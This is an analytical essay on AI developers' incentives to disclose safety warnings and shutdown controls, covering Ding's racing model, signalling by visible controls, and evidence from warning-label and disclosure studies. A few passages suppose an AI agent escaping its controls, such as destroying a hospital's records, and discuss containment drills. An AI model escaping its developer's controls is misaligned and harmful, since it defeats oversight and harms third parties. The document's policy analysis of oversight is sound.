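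In the running example, a disclosure revealed only how ready a developer was to stop its systems. The Mythos warning revealed two things. A shutdown control may also do so if customers wonder why the product needs one. When a disclosure reveals a second thing, a developer can lose by sharing good news about safety.

The concern about rivals predates Mythos. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that if developers shared the results of dangerous-capability tests, competitors might rush out their own models, or learn that they were falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up.

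### A warning that doubles as a progress report

In Ding's model, a developer that has just finished a safety test knows three things its rival does not: whether the test produced proof of a dangerous capability, whether its own research has reached an advanced stage, and what it would cost to publish the proof. That cost includes outside validation and removing details that would help attackers. A developer with proof can issue a warning or say nothing, but one without proof has to stay silent because it cannot fake the evidence.

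The warning Ding considers proves the danger but includes no details about research progress. Anthropic's actual announcement also summarised Mythos's benchmark results, but Ding omits such details to isolate what a rival can infer from the warning alone.

Defenders then take protective measures, such as patching software. The rival decides whether to keep to its schedule or accelerate, for instance by starting a training run earlier or moving engineers and computing power to capability research.

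Ding illustrates the rival's decision with invented numbers. If the developer is advanced, the two are competing for a valuable market, and accelerating is worth 10 to the rival. Otherwise it is worth nothing. In either case, accelerating reduces the rival's payoff by 3, and by another 3 in accident risk if the danger is real. After a warning, the rival therefore gains 4 by accelerating if the developer is advanced and loses 6 if it is not. It breaks even when it is 60% sure that the developer is advanced.

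Proof of danger is more common in advanced projects. In the example, 70% of developers with such proof are advanced, compared with 10% of those without it. A warning therefore gives the rival a reason to slow down, since it confirms the danger, and a reason to hurry, since it suggests that the developer is ahead. With no news, the rival would lose 1.4 on average by accelerating, so it keeps to its schedule.

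The developer earns a return $b$ from reporting, which combines the value it places on better defences with any outside reward. It pays a publication cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If the rival accelerates, an advanced developer loses 3 and any other developer loses 1, because the advanced one has a lead to protect. Let $x$ be the probability that the rival accelerates after a warning. Among developers with proof, the shares that report are

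$$\frac{b-3x}{12}\ \text{(advanced)}, \qquad \frac{b-x}{12}\ \text{(others)}.$$

Advanced developers report less often whenever $x$ is above zero.

### Why the rival accelerates only some of the time

Suppose the return to reporting is 4. If the rival never accelerated, a third of developers with proof would report, whatever their progress. Advanced developers would then issue 70% of warnings, so the rival would want to accelerate.

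If the rival always accelerated after a warning, 8% of advanced developers with proof would send one, compared with 25% of other developers with proof. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced developers, so the rival would lose by accelerating.

The outcome lies between these extremes, with the rival accelerating after 61% of warnings. Among developers with proof of danger, about 18% of the advanced ones report it, compared with 28% of the others. Exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced developers. At that share, the rival does equally well whether or not it accelerates, so it has no reason to change its behaviour. In Ding's example, a developer whose publication cost is 3 reports if it is not advanced and stays silent if it is, although the evidence of danger is the same.

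Real companies do not choose at random, but Ding shows that a similar pattern arises when acceleration costs some rivals more than others, for example because some have spare computing power. Each rival then makes a definite choice, and the 61% is the chance that a developer faces one that accelerates.

The prediction that leaders withhold more depends on rivals still being able to catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage rivals, so advanced developers would have more reason to disclose. Ding's model therefore fits a close race among frontier developers better than a market with one dominant company.

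When the return to reporting is 1 or less, there is a second equilibrium in which no developer ever warns. Developers stay silent because the rival would treat any warning as proof of an advanced project and accelerate. Since no one warns, no one finds out that the rival's belief is wrong. Ding argues that this equilibrium is fragile, because developers without a lead could gain from warning under a wider range of rival responses than advanced developers could.

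### Paying developers to warn

A regulator that wants more warnings might reward them. In Ding's example, a report is worth 0.75 to the developer because of its own interest in avoiding an accident. Any further return comes from outside, and a subsidy, good publicity or legal protection would all work the same way.

A public warning lets defenders reduce the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, but a rival that accelerates in response raises it by 4. Warnings therefore make people safer if the rival accelerates after fewer than 75% of them. The table gives results for several rewards, with changes in risk compared with a market where nobody can issue warnings.

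| Outside reward | Advanced developers reporting | Others reporting | Warnings after which the rival accelerates | Change in accident probability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel | 31% | 33% | 8% | −0.159 |

A modest reward for warnings reduces the risk, and 1.725 is the best reward when all warnings are public. Larger rewards produce more warnings but also make the rival speed up after more of them, and eventually the extra racing does more harm than the warnings prevent. If a developer itself stood to lose enough from an accident, any reward would increase the risk.

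A regulator might not notice the problem, even after checking that the warnings were accurate and came from the same mix of developers. Advanced developers issue 60% of public warnings whatever the reward, until the rival accelerates after every warning. A bigger reward tempts more advanced developers to report, but the rival then accelerates more often, which deters just enough of them to keep the share at 60%. When rivals differ in their costs, the share rises with the reward, but by less than it would if rivals did not react.

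Ding proves that voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident on average if developers get no outside reward for them. A developer that gains only safety from a warning will send it only if it expects the defensive benefit to exceed the harm from a faster rival. The guarantee doesn't cover warnings that benefit the developer in other ways, such as the Mythos announcement if Altman was right that it worked as marketing. It can also fail if a faster rival endangers people whose losses the developer does not count.

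### Warning defenders in private

Ding then adds a confidential channel that lets a developer warn defenders without the rival finding out. In the example, this channel reaches fewer defenders than a public warning does, so a private report lowers the probability of an accident by 2 points instead of 3. The private report is therefore worth 3.75 to the developer, compared with 4 for a public warning.

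An advanced developer that reports privately gives up 0.25 but avoids the risk of losing 3 if its rival accelerates after a public warning. Public and private reporting are equally good for the developer when the rival accelerates after one in twelve public warnings (8.33%). If the rival accelerated more often, every advanced developer would report privately. Public warnings would then come only from developers without a lead, so the rival would stop accelerating in response, and advanced developers would go back to warning publicly.

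The private channel therefore reduces the share of public warnings that set off acceleration from 61% to 8%. About a third of the advanced developers that report do so privately, and more developers of both kinds report. Even public warnings become slightly more common, rising from 4.2% to 4.9% of all projects, because going public is less dangerous. Accident risk falls by more than six times as much as it does without the channel, but still by only 0.16 percentage points from a starting level of 3.6%.

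The confidential channel also makes it safer to reward reports. If public and private reports earn the same bonus, a larger bonus leaves the 0.25 difference between them unchanged, so the rival has no reason to accelerate more often. But in this example, the developer won't use the channel if a private report is worth less than about 2.2 to it.

Compulsory publication would make an accident more likely in this setting. If every developer with proof had to publish it, 70% of warnings would come from advanced developers and the rival would always accelerate. With Ding's numbers, the probability of an accident would rise by 0.2 points. When publication is voluntary, some leaders stay silent, so rivals can infer less about a developer's progress from a public warning. Compulsion removes that protection. The calculation covers only warnings that rivals can see, so it doesn't count against requiring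 reports to a regulator that keeps them confidential.

### How far the racing result reaches

The numbers in Ding's model illustrate its logic and are not estimates based on data from actual companies. The model has one developer and one rival, and each makes a single decision. It assumes that the rival never issues its own warnings and that the confidential channel never leaks.

The 2026 record offers only weak support for the model. Public documents cannot show whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Shortly after the announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its models for cyber defence, but that is not the kind of capability push the model describes. A clearer reaction to a rival's progress came in mathematics, though it involved no safety warning. OpenAI said it launched a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous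 question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

Experimental evidence supports the assumption that falling behind makes people less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' unsafe choices depended on what their opponent had done and on whether they were ahead or behind. Their measured attitudes to risk did not significantly predict those choices after accounting for the course of the race. But the participants were individuals playing a simplified game, whereas a company has a board, lawyers and a training schedule that it cannot change quickly.

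Results from other models differ on whether rivals become more dangerous when they know more. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models two competitors that divide their effort between performance and safety. They compete less if they learn that they are far apart, and cut corners if they learn that they are close. In this model, open information is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead makes victory nearly certain, and it is usually safer when luck plays a larger part.

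Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reached a result even more favourable to openness. In that model, three racing developers get through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months, while a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months. If every developer published its capability findings at once, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Ding's developer reveals only a hint of its progress, so its rival still has a lead to chase. Gan's result requires every developer to publish all its capability findings, which is a much larger change than issuing a few more safety warnings.

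Secrecy can also make it harder for companies to coordinate on slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that others see a company's internal capabilities only after a delay, so a rival can break an understanding to go slowly before anyone notices. Yet some transparency can be worse than none. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms that barely trust each other can both stop at the same time with no transparency. As each sees more of what the other is doing, it is tempted to keep racing until it sees the other stop, so they no longer stop together. It makes sense for one firm to stop first and count on the other to follow only when transparency is much higher.

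Ding's result is therefore most plausible when the race is close, a small lead is very valuable and no agreement to slow down is in place. These conditions fairly describe the frontier developers in 2026. The result does not imply that rivals should know less about one another in general.

### Rivals that doubt the danger

In Ding's model, the rival fully believes that the danger is real because the evidence is verified. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, considers rivals that may not believe it. In its model, two developers each have a private system for detecting risk. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

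In the model, developers fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings fail to bring about joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap. A developer that discloses only its most alarming evidence can also lose a rival's trust, because the rival may suspect it of exaggerating to slow others down. Warnings are most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself.

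The two papers have conflicting implications for what a rival should see. A rival that can nearly reproduce a dangerous result is probably close behind in research, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that close competitors are most likely to cut corners on safety. The developer whose warning would be most credible may therefore also have the most to fear from sending it.

Ding's confidential channel lets defenders patch software without alerting the rival, which is enough when someone else can fix the flaw. But if the danger is that both developers are building systems they could not stop, the rival has to change its own plans, so it needs to receive the warning. An outside evaluator that both companies trust could confirm the danger without revealing details of either company's progress, although neither model includes that arrangement.

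### When a visible control signals danger

Whereas rivals are trying to catch up with the developer, customers want to know how hazardous its model is. The presence of a shutdown control may give them a clue.

The figures in this example are invented. One model in five is high-hazard, with a 10% chance of causing an accident, and the rest are low-hazard, with a 1% chance. An accident costs buyers 100, and a shutdown control halves the expected loss. The expected loss from a high-hazard model is therefore 10 without a control and 5 with one, and from a low-hazard model it is 1 without a control and 0.5 with one. Buyers can see whether a developer has a control but cannot tell which kind of model it sells.

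In an example with 20 high-hazard developers and 80 low-hazard ones, a control halves a model's expected loss, from 10 to 5 for high-hazard developers and from 1 to 0.5 for low-hazard ones. If 80% of high-hazard developers and 20% of low-hazard ones show a control, 16 of each kind have one, and their average expected loss is 2.75. Of the 68 developers without a control, only four are high-hazard, so the average there is 1.53. Buyers are therefore right to worry more when they see a control, even though it halves the danger of every model that has it.

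| | Mostly high-hazard developers have it | Mostly low-hazard developers have it | Everyone must have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss where buyers see a control | 2.75 | 0.76 | 1.40 |
| Expected loss where they see none | 1.53 | 5.50 | n/a |
| Average over the whole market | 1.92 | 2.28 | 1.40 |

The middle column reverses the adoption rates, so 20% of high-hazard developers and 80% of low-hazard developers show a control. In that case, seeing a control is very reassuring and not seeing one is alarming.

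Shutdown controls could be more common among developers with dangerous models or among those with safer ones. A control prevents ten times as much expected loss at a high-hazard developer as at a low-hazard one, so if developers pay for accidents, those with the most dangerous models have the most reason to install it. But a careful company may both train safer models and build better controls. Controls are more likely to accompany safer models if most of the harm falls on people outside the company, since a high-hazard developer then saves little by preventing it.

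For a low-hazard developer in the first column, showing a control raises buyers' expected loss from 1.53 to 2.75. If buyers reduce what they will pay by the same amount, the developer loses 1.22 per customer even though the control makes its product safer. It could avoid this loss by building the control and not mentioning it. If customers would notice the control anyway, the developer may decide not to build it because it signals danger, which would leave people without the protection as well as the information.

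A visible shutdown control can reassure buyers even when high-hazard developers are more likely to have one, because the control also reduces harm. If 20% of low-hazard developers have one, seeing a control reassures buyers as long as fewer than about half of high-hazard developers have one. If the control is less effective, buyers start to see it as a warning sign at a lower share.

The market's expected loss is lower in the first column (1.92) than in the second (2.28) because more of the controls are on the models that need them. Customers would therefore penalize controls in the market that uses them better. An observer who judged the two markets by how reassuring a shutdown control looked would wrongly conclude that the second was safer.

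If every developer must have a control, having one no longer signals danger, and the average loss falls to 1.40. Buyers become less worried about every developer. For developers that had no control before, the expected loss falls from 1.53 to 1.40, but that gain of 0.13 per customer may not cover the price of a control, in which case they would oppose the requirement. Requiring developers to publish warnings, by contrast, worsens the racing problem in Ding's model.

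### Which controls developers would hide or advertise

Neither Ding nor the ICML paper models shutdown controls, but the same reasoning suggests when disclosing a control would reveal research progress. Rivals would learn nothing from hearing that a developer can suspend accounts, since every online service can do that. But if the developer disclosed a system for halting thousands of research agents at once, rivals would learn that it runs that many. Developers with the most advanced internal systems would therefore be the most reluctant to describe how they contain those systems. Developers would also gain less from describing a control than from reporting a software flaw, since outsiders can patch a flaw but can do little with another company's shutdown procedure.

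Developers have a reason to advertise controls that customers want even if the model is safe, such as the ability to suspend a stolen account or return to an older model when an update breaks something. MuleSoft sells a product that can halt AI agents, and the businesses that buy it are mostly concerned with their own agents. Controls that are useful only if the model itself acts dangerously, such as isolating it inside the developer's network or cutting power to its servers, are more likely to alarm customers, so developers are less likely to mention them.

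Whether publicising a safety test helps a developer also depends on how hard the test is to pass. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2018) extended the theory of countersignaling, in which boasting can make a strong firm look weaker. It found that economists at universities with doctoral programmes used a title in their voicemail greetings less often (6 out of 128) than those at other universities (33 out of 121). Boasting does not make a firm look weaker if the standard is so demanding that even the weakest firm to meet it is impressive. Announcing "we have an off switch" may therefore do little for a developer's reputation, while passing a hard containment drill run by outsiders would be worth publicising. The paper also found that compulsory disclosure can help those with good news, because nobody can then accuse them of being too eager to share it.

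### Telling the cases apart

Whether a visible control is a bad sign depends on who adopts it, which researchers can measure. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million websites against automated tests for spam, spyware and similar problems. A seal of approval should raise a buyer's confidence only if sites with the seal are more trustworthy than sites without it. Among sites with the best-known seal, TRUSTe, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. TRUSTe relied largely on sites' own assessments. A stricter programme, BBBOnLine, appeared to certify better sites than average, but only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, which is too few to be confident of the difference.

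A shutdown control is harder to study than a seal because it also changes the outcome. In the first column of the illustration, developers with a control have more hazardous models but suffer less damage from each accident. Investigators would need to count how often a model did something that called for a shutdown, and record the resulting harm separately. More frequent emergencies at developers with controls would suggest that a control is a danger signal. But those developers may also detect more of their emergencies, so every company would need monitoring of the same quality.

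Users' behaviour can also mislead investigators. *Voluntary Product Safety Certification* describes how certified products can have more accidents because people take less care with them. Similarly, a business that trusts its supplier's off switch might give an AI agent wider access to its systems. Investigators could then mistake the effects of riskier use for evidence that models with off switches are more dangerous. Testing models before customers get access would avoid this problem. Even then, there are too few frontier developers for a comparison like Edelman's, and detailed evidence from inside a handful of companies would probably be more informative than their accident rates.

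Buyers' beliefs are easier to measure. A developer could describe its shutdown controls to a random half of prospective customers and compare sign-up rates between the two halves. A lower rate among those told about the controls would show that customers treat the controls as a sign of danger, whether or not they are right.

To test Ding's prediction, an oversight body would need confidential records of all of developers' safety test results. It could then check whether developers with a lead published fewer of their dangerous findings than other developers did. It would also have to compare what a rival did after a warning with what it had already planned, because a training run that starts a week after the warning may have been scheduled months before.

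## How people respond to silence and to warning labels

The best evidence on how buyers react, short of a trial with a developer's own customers, comes from laboratory games about disclosure and several decades of research on warning labels. This evidence bears on two assumptions behind unraveling, that buyers hold silence against a firm and that they understand what it discloses.

### What players made of silence

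In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) turned the unraveling argument into a two-player game. The sender sees a secret number and can show it to the receiver or say nothing, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses and senders earn more for high guesses, much as a developer earns more when buyers think well of its product. If unraveling worked, only senders with the lowest number would stay silent.

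Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high. Jin and colleagues also asked players what they expected others to do. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average and correlated closely with how much senders withheld. Senders with poor numbers had therefore correctly judged that they would do better by staying silent than by disclosing.

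Receivers did better when the experimenters revealed the secret number after every round. With enough of this feedback, play moved towards full disclosure, as the theory predicts.

Buyers of AI services will rarely get such feedback about shutdown. A player who guesses too high finds out within a minute and can be warier in the next round. A bank that buys from a silent developer might use the model for years without an emergency, and so without learning how the developer would handle one. A VoxEU column on the experiment concluded that "policymakers should help customers to understand the sound of silence". The results suggest that inattentive buyers, who affected the cutoff in the running example, are common enough to matter, but they don't show what share of AI customers would be inattentive.

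### Hiding bad news in a long answer

Firms that have to disclose something can still make it hard to read. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, studied this with a game in which senders could not stay silent. The 294 players played 30 rounds, switching at random between sender and receiver. The sender had to report a secret number from 1 to 10 truthfully, but could write it as a sum of up to 20 numbers. A sender with a 3 could send "3" or a table of 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to 3. The receiver had 60 seconds to work out the secret number.

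In theory, senders should use long tables only for the lowest secret numbers, and they partly did. More than 72% of senders with a 9 or 10 used tables of five numbers or fewer, and more than 72% of those with a 1 or 2 used tables of at least 15. But receivers didn't fully account for this pattern. Their guesses averaged 1.2 too high when the secret number was 1 and 0.4 too low when it was 10.

This time, feedback after every round did not solve the problem. Receivers' mistakes became smaller, but in the last ten rounds, senders whose number was 5 or less still split it into more than ten numbers on average. Splitting still raised receivers' guesses, so senders had good reason to do it.

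Asked at the end how senders behaved, receivers described it quite accurately. Based on those beliefs, they would have guessed about 2.5 for the long tables if they had ignored the contents and considered only the length. They actually guessed 4.2, and the true average was 3.7. Jin and colleagues attributed the high guesses to overconfidence in arithmetic. When 160 players took a paid test of four long sums, 34% got all four right but 42% thought they had. Their estimate of other people's average score was almost exactly correct.

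The published version, *Complex Disclosure* (2021), makes a weaker claim, leaving open whether receivers were overconfident or naive about senders' motives. This matters for policy because naive buyers would benefit from a warning that developers may bury bad results in long documents. Overconfident buyers already know this but believe they would spot a bad result, so they need a shorter document or someone else to read it.

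### Choosing among AI systems of unknown quality

Erlei and colleagues ran a similar test with AI as the product. They recruited 330 participants from an online panel. Each participant made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin photograph showed cancer, ten on loan applications and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could answer for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents.

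Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, or lemons, only 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, but a third of the lemons scored as well as the good systems, just as a real model can do well on a benchmark and badly on a customer's own data. A final group of 30 people, who faced nine lemons, also saw a rating of data quality. With both ratings, they could identify the one good system with certainty.

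Participants who saw only names learned little, even though they found out after every decision whether it was correct. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. With nine lemons, a system picked at random would be right less than a quarter of the time, compared with the roughly 55% that Erlei and colleagues expected from unaided people. Yet participants in the nine-lemon market who lacked full information delegated about a third of their decisions.

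The accuracy score had no clear effect on how often people delegated. It helped because those who did delegate chose better systems.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system with a high score is right | Extra correct answers per ten decisions from seeing scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 34% | 0.3 (too small to distinguish from zero) |

When nine systems are lemons, four systems have a high score, and three of those four are lemons, so even someone who reads the scores carefully would do better to answer alone. A developer's statement that it has a containment plan may have the same weakness. If most developers could truthfully make the statement but few had rehearsed their plans, buyers who relied on the statement would usually be disappointed.

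Full disclosure added about three correct answers per ten decisions, compared with names alone. Participants still delegated only 58% of their decisions, even though they could see a system that was right nine times out of ten. Their reluctance cost them 147 coins each on average, or about five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI regardless of its rating.

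In the running example, a developer that proves a readiness of 90 can charge 90. If customers hold back even from a system they know to be good, the developer will earn less than 90, and fewer developers will pay for proof. This may overstate the problem, because participants were choosing between an AI and themselves. A company that has already decided to buy an AI service may respond more strongly to a difference between two suppliers.

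The experiment also provides little evidence about strategic silence. The researchers decided which scores to show, so participants had no reason to think that a missing score meant a developer was hiding a bad one.

### Whether people heed warnings

Studies of warning labels provide a larger body of evidence on how people respond to bad news. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) combined 243 results from 66 articles and measured the labels' effects as correlations, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a perfect link. Labels that urge people to cut down or stop had a correlation of 0.32 with attention but only 0.18 with behaviour. If half of people saw the label and half complied overall, a correlation of 0.18 would mean that 59% of those who saw it complied, compared with 41% of those who did not see it.

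Labels that explain how to use a product safely did much better. Their correlation with behaviour was 0.39, or about 70% against 30% on the same assumptions. Such advice is probably easier to follow because people do not have to give up the product. For AI services, this favours specific instructions, such as keeping a backup supplier in case of a shutdown or restricting what an agent can access. Customers who are told only that advanced AI may be hard to control can do nothing in response except stop using it.

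People also react less to warnings in practice than they say they would. Grummon's *Sugary drink warnings* pooled 23 experiments with more than 16,000 participants and found that warnings reduced hypothetical purchases and consumption by 0.32 standard deviations, but actual purchases and consumption by only 0.17. A survey asking companies whether a visible shutdown control would put them off might therefore exaggerate how much the danger it signals would deter them.

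A warning can stir strong feelings without improving people's understanding of the risk. Noar (2020) analysed 57 studies of cigarette warnings, with 42,854 participants in 13 countries. Warnings with pictures made people think much more about the risks and feel more fear than text alone did, but had no detectable effect on how likely they thought harm was. Similarly, a vivid account of an emergency shutdown could alarm a developer's customers but leave them no better at judging its models.

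### Warning about everything

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, is the best-known case of over-warning. It requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to significant amounts of any of the roughly 900 chemicals that the state lists as able to cause cancer or reproductive harm. Private parties can sue over a missing warning, and penalties run up to \$2,500 a day for each violation. Businesses face no comparable penalty for unnecessary warnings, so many post them without testing whether their products need them. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, which forms when beans are roasted. The state exempted coffee the following year.

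Warnings become less informative to a careful reader as more safe products carry them. Suppose, as an invented example, that one product in ten is hazardous and that all hazardous products carry a warning. If 5% of safe products also carry one, a product with a warning has a 69% chance of being hazardous. If 80% of safe products do, the chance falls to 12%, barely above the 10% for a product chosen at random. The absence of a warning would still be reassuring, but shoppers would seldom see a product without one.

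Developers have similar incentives if they expect lawsuits over risks they failed to mention. If every system card included a warning that the model might act against instructions, the warning would no longer alarm customers or help them choose a model.

### How Chile's labels changed food

Chile's warning labels are more selective. Since June 2016, packaged foods have needed a black label on the front for each legal limit they exceed on sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. The first limits for solid food included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) studied breakfast cereal using the purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers.

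Sales of labelled cereals fell by 26.4% relative to unlabelled ones, and the gap lasted throughout the study period. The size and duration of the drop depended heavily on what shoppers already believed. It faded after about six months for cereals they already thought were high in calories, but stayed at around 40% for those they had thought fairly healthy. These beliefs were measured in a survey of 1,500 people in neighbouring Argentina, which had no such labels at the time, so they are only a proxy for what Chileans thought.

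Manufacturers responded by changing their recipes. Of the 55 cereals over the calorie limit in 2016, 13 no longer exceeded it by 2018, and eight of those were right at the threshold. Nine of the 27 cereals over the sugar limit also came down to within it. Across the market, weighted by earlier sales, sugar concentration fell by 11.5% and calorie concentration by 2.8%.

Barahona and colleagues then built a model of the market to separate the two responses. If only shoppers had reacted, the labels would have been worth 1.1% of what people spent on cereal. Manufacturers' changes to prices and recipes raised the benefit to 1.8%. Some of it went to people who ignored the labels, because their usual cereal now contained less sugar.

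A published measure of shutdown readiness might likewise lead developers to improve their controls to avoid a bad mark, even if few customers read it. The cereal results suggest that a bad mark would most hurt developers that customers had assumed were well prepared, which gives those developers a particular reason to oppose the measure.

But manufacturers changed their products only where they could do so cheaply. *Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to all packaged food. Manufacturers reformulated nearly every yogurt over the limits, because sweeteners can replace the sugar. They reformulated only 5% of the cookies that would have needed a label, because a cookie without sugar may crumble. Overall, shoppers bought 9% less sugar and 6% fewer calories per dollar. The labels also didn't help shoppers choose within categories that made up 59%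 of spending, because virtually all or none of the products in each had labels.

An AI developer could likewise add account suspension in response to a label but be unwilling to monitor every agent inside its own network. Developers would also aim for the pass mark. If a label required them to stop an agent within 30 minutes, many would probably take just under 30. In Barahona and colleagues' model, a stricter limit for cereal worked better than the one that gave shoppers the most information, because more manufacturers changed their recipes. A regulator choosing a pass mark for shutdown would need to consider how developers would respond. It would also need a reliable test, and a containment drill is much harder to standardise than a measurement of sugar.

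### When a warning builds trust

A warning can increase sales of a product when delivery is far off. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, showed 71 smokers an advertisement for a new cigarette brand and let them order packs. Half saw a version with a health warning. Among smokers who expected delivery within a day, those who saw the warning ordered 0.75 packs on average, compared with 3.0 for the others. When delivery was three months away, those who saw the warning ordered more, averaging 5.2 packs compared with 0.9.

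The same reversal appeared when time passed before the decision. Women who saw a warning in an advertisement for an artificial sweetener bought less than women who saw no warning if they could buy it immediately, but more if they had to wait two weeks. Men found an advertisement for a hair-loss drug equally trustworthy with or without a warning when they rated it immediately, but trusted the version with the warning more when they rated it two weeks later.

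Steinhart and colleagues argue that a warning makes people aware of a specific side effect and also makes the seller seem honest about drawbacks. The side effect matters less to people as time passes or when the purchase is far off, but the impression of honesty lasts longer. Companies often choose an AI supplier months before they give its agents any important work. By then, their staff might have forgotten the weaknesses in a system card and remember only that the developer had been frank about them.

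That would give developers a reason to disclose, but a troubling one, because customers would trust the developer more without remembering what to guard against. But the evidence is weak. Groups in the cigarette study averaged fewer than 20 people, their orders varied enormously, and several of the comparisons barely reached statistical significance. The much larger reviews of warning labels found that, on average, warnings change behaviour in the intended direction. The cigarette and sweetener results show that the timing of a warning may matter, but they are not a good estimate of how much.

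### Warnings as a legal defence

Steinhart and colleagues also note that warnings shield firms from liability, and cigarette makers in the United States benefited from this for decades. A 1965 law made them print on every pack that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". A 1969 law strengthened the wording but stopped states from imposing their own health requirements on advertising for labeled cigarettes. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the 1969 law barred claims that companies should have put stronger warnings in their later advertising, although claims of fraud and broken promises could go ahead.

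The companies also argued that smokers knew the risk and chose to take it. The warning helped shift the blame onto smokers, even though it had done little to stop people smoking. In the 1988 Cipollone trial, the jury assigned 80% of the responsibility to the smoker, Rose Cipollone.

A firm in this position may prefer a vague warning because a precise one drives away more customers. UNC Lineberger's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* reports that, in an analysis of 24 studies, warnings about specific health harms generally discouraged vaping more than warnings about addiction. A vague warning still lets the firm say that customers knew of the risk, though a court could find the warning inadequate.

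Many chatbots display a notice that the model can make mistakes. The notice might help a developer defend against a claim from a customer who relied on a wrong answer, but it doesn't cover whether the developer could stop an agent that had escaped its controls. It would also be a weak defence against other victims. If an escaped agent destroyed the records of a hospital that had never used the product, the developer could hardly argue that the hospital had read the notice and accepted the risk. Developers that worry mainly about claims from their own customers therefore have more reason to publish broad disclaimers than precise accounts of how containment could fail.

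### What changes when the buyers are experts

Most participants in these studies were students, shoppers or online volunteers. Large companies that buy AI services have staff to question a silent developer, so they should be much less likely to overlook silence. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, participants who rated their knowledge of AI more highly tended to earn more, though they delegated no more or less than others.

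Expertise helps less when information is ambiguous. Erlei and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists made better diagnoses when an AI signal was certain but failed to adjust their beliefs when it was uncertain. In another study they cite, endoscopists combined AI advice with their own judgement quite rationally. Evidence about shutdown is usually uncertain. For example, a security team may know that a developer ran a drill but not how realistic it was.

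Experts may also decide not to read a disclosure they could understand. In *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity*, Qu, Williams and colleagues (2024) had people play a game in which they earned more by matching what others did. Skilled players were less likely to analyse a difficult disclosure when they had to coordinate, especially if they thought others would not understand it. Investors who need to anticipate the market are in much the same position, and purchasing managers who feel safe with the supplier everyone else uses may be too.

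Experts should not treat a long document as an admission of weakness. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022) found that the complexity of companies' reports does not simply rise as performance worsens, because managers use complexity both to obscure and to inform. A full account of how a developer would contain its models probably needs many pages. A brief one may be easier to absorb, but it can make readers complacent. The American Accounting Association (2017) described an experiment with 203 people in which readers of clear company reports relied less on outside information than readers of difficult ones.

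The lack of feedback is the hardest problem for experts to overcome. A bank's staff soon learn how often an AI service goes down, but not how well its supplier would contain a model. They could partly make up for this by asking to observe a drill before signing, but probably only a large customer has the bargaining power to get one. Even then, the developer would probably require the customer to keep the result confidential.

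## What happened when disclosure became compulsory

A disclosure law can give every buyer information that only a large customer could otherwise negotiate for. It also lets researchers see what previously silent firms had been hiding. Studies of such laws, and of industries where disclosure stayed voluntary, show how much firms withhold in practice and whether a mandate makes anyone safer.

### What firms had kept back

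American food makers could choose whether to print nutrition information until a 1990 law required it on most products. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared labels and supermarket sales of salad dressing before and after the change. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label but most of the fattier ones did not, so unraveling was incomplete. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat, and shoppers could not tell a moderately fatty one from the fattiest. When labels became compulsory, sales of high-fat dressings fell, which suggests that some shoppers had not been suspicious enough of a missing label. However, the law applied to all shoppers at once, so the study cannot rule out that they were turning against fat anyway.

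Health maintenance organizations (HMOs) are insurers that mostly restrict patients to their own network of doctors. No federal law required them to publish information about their quality, but they could apply for accreditation from an independent body, which published its decisions, including refusals. *Competition and disclosure incentives* (Jin, 2005) reports that only 36% had applied by the end of 1998. These HMOs covered 69% of HMO patients, so those that had not applied tended to be smaller. Applying cost \$10,000, plus \$20,000 to \$90,000 for preparation, which a large insurer could easily afford. Some large employers, such as Xerox, also required or requested accreditation. *Competition and health plan performance* (Scanlon, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2005) found that HMOs that published their results did better on clinical measures and patient surveys than those that did not.

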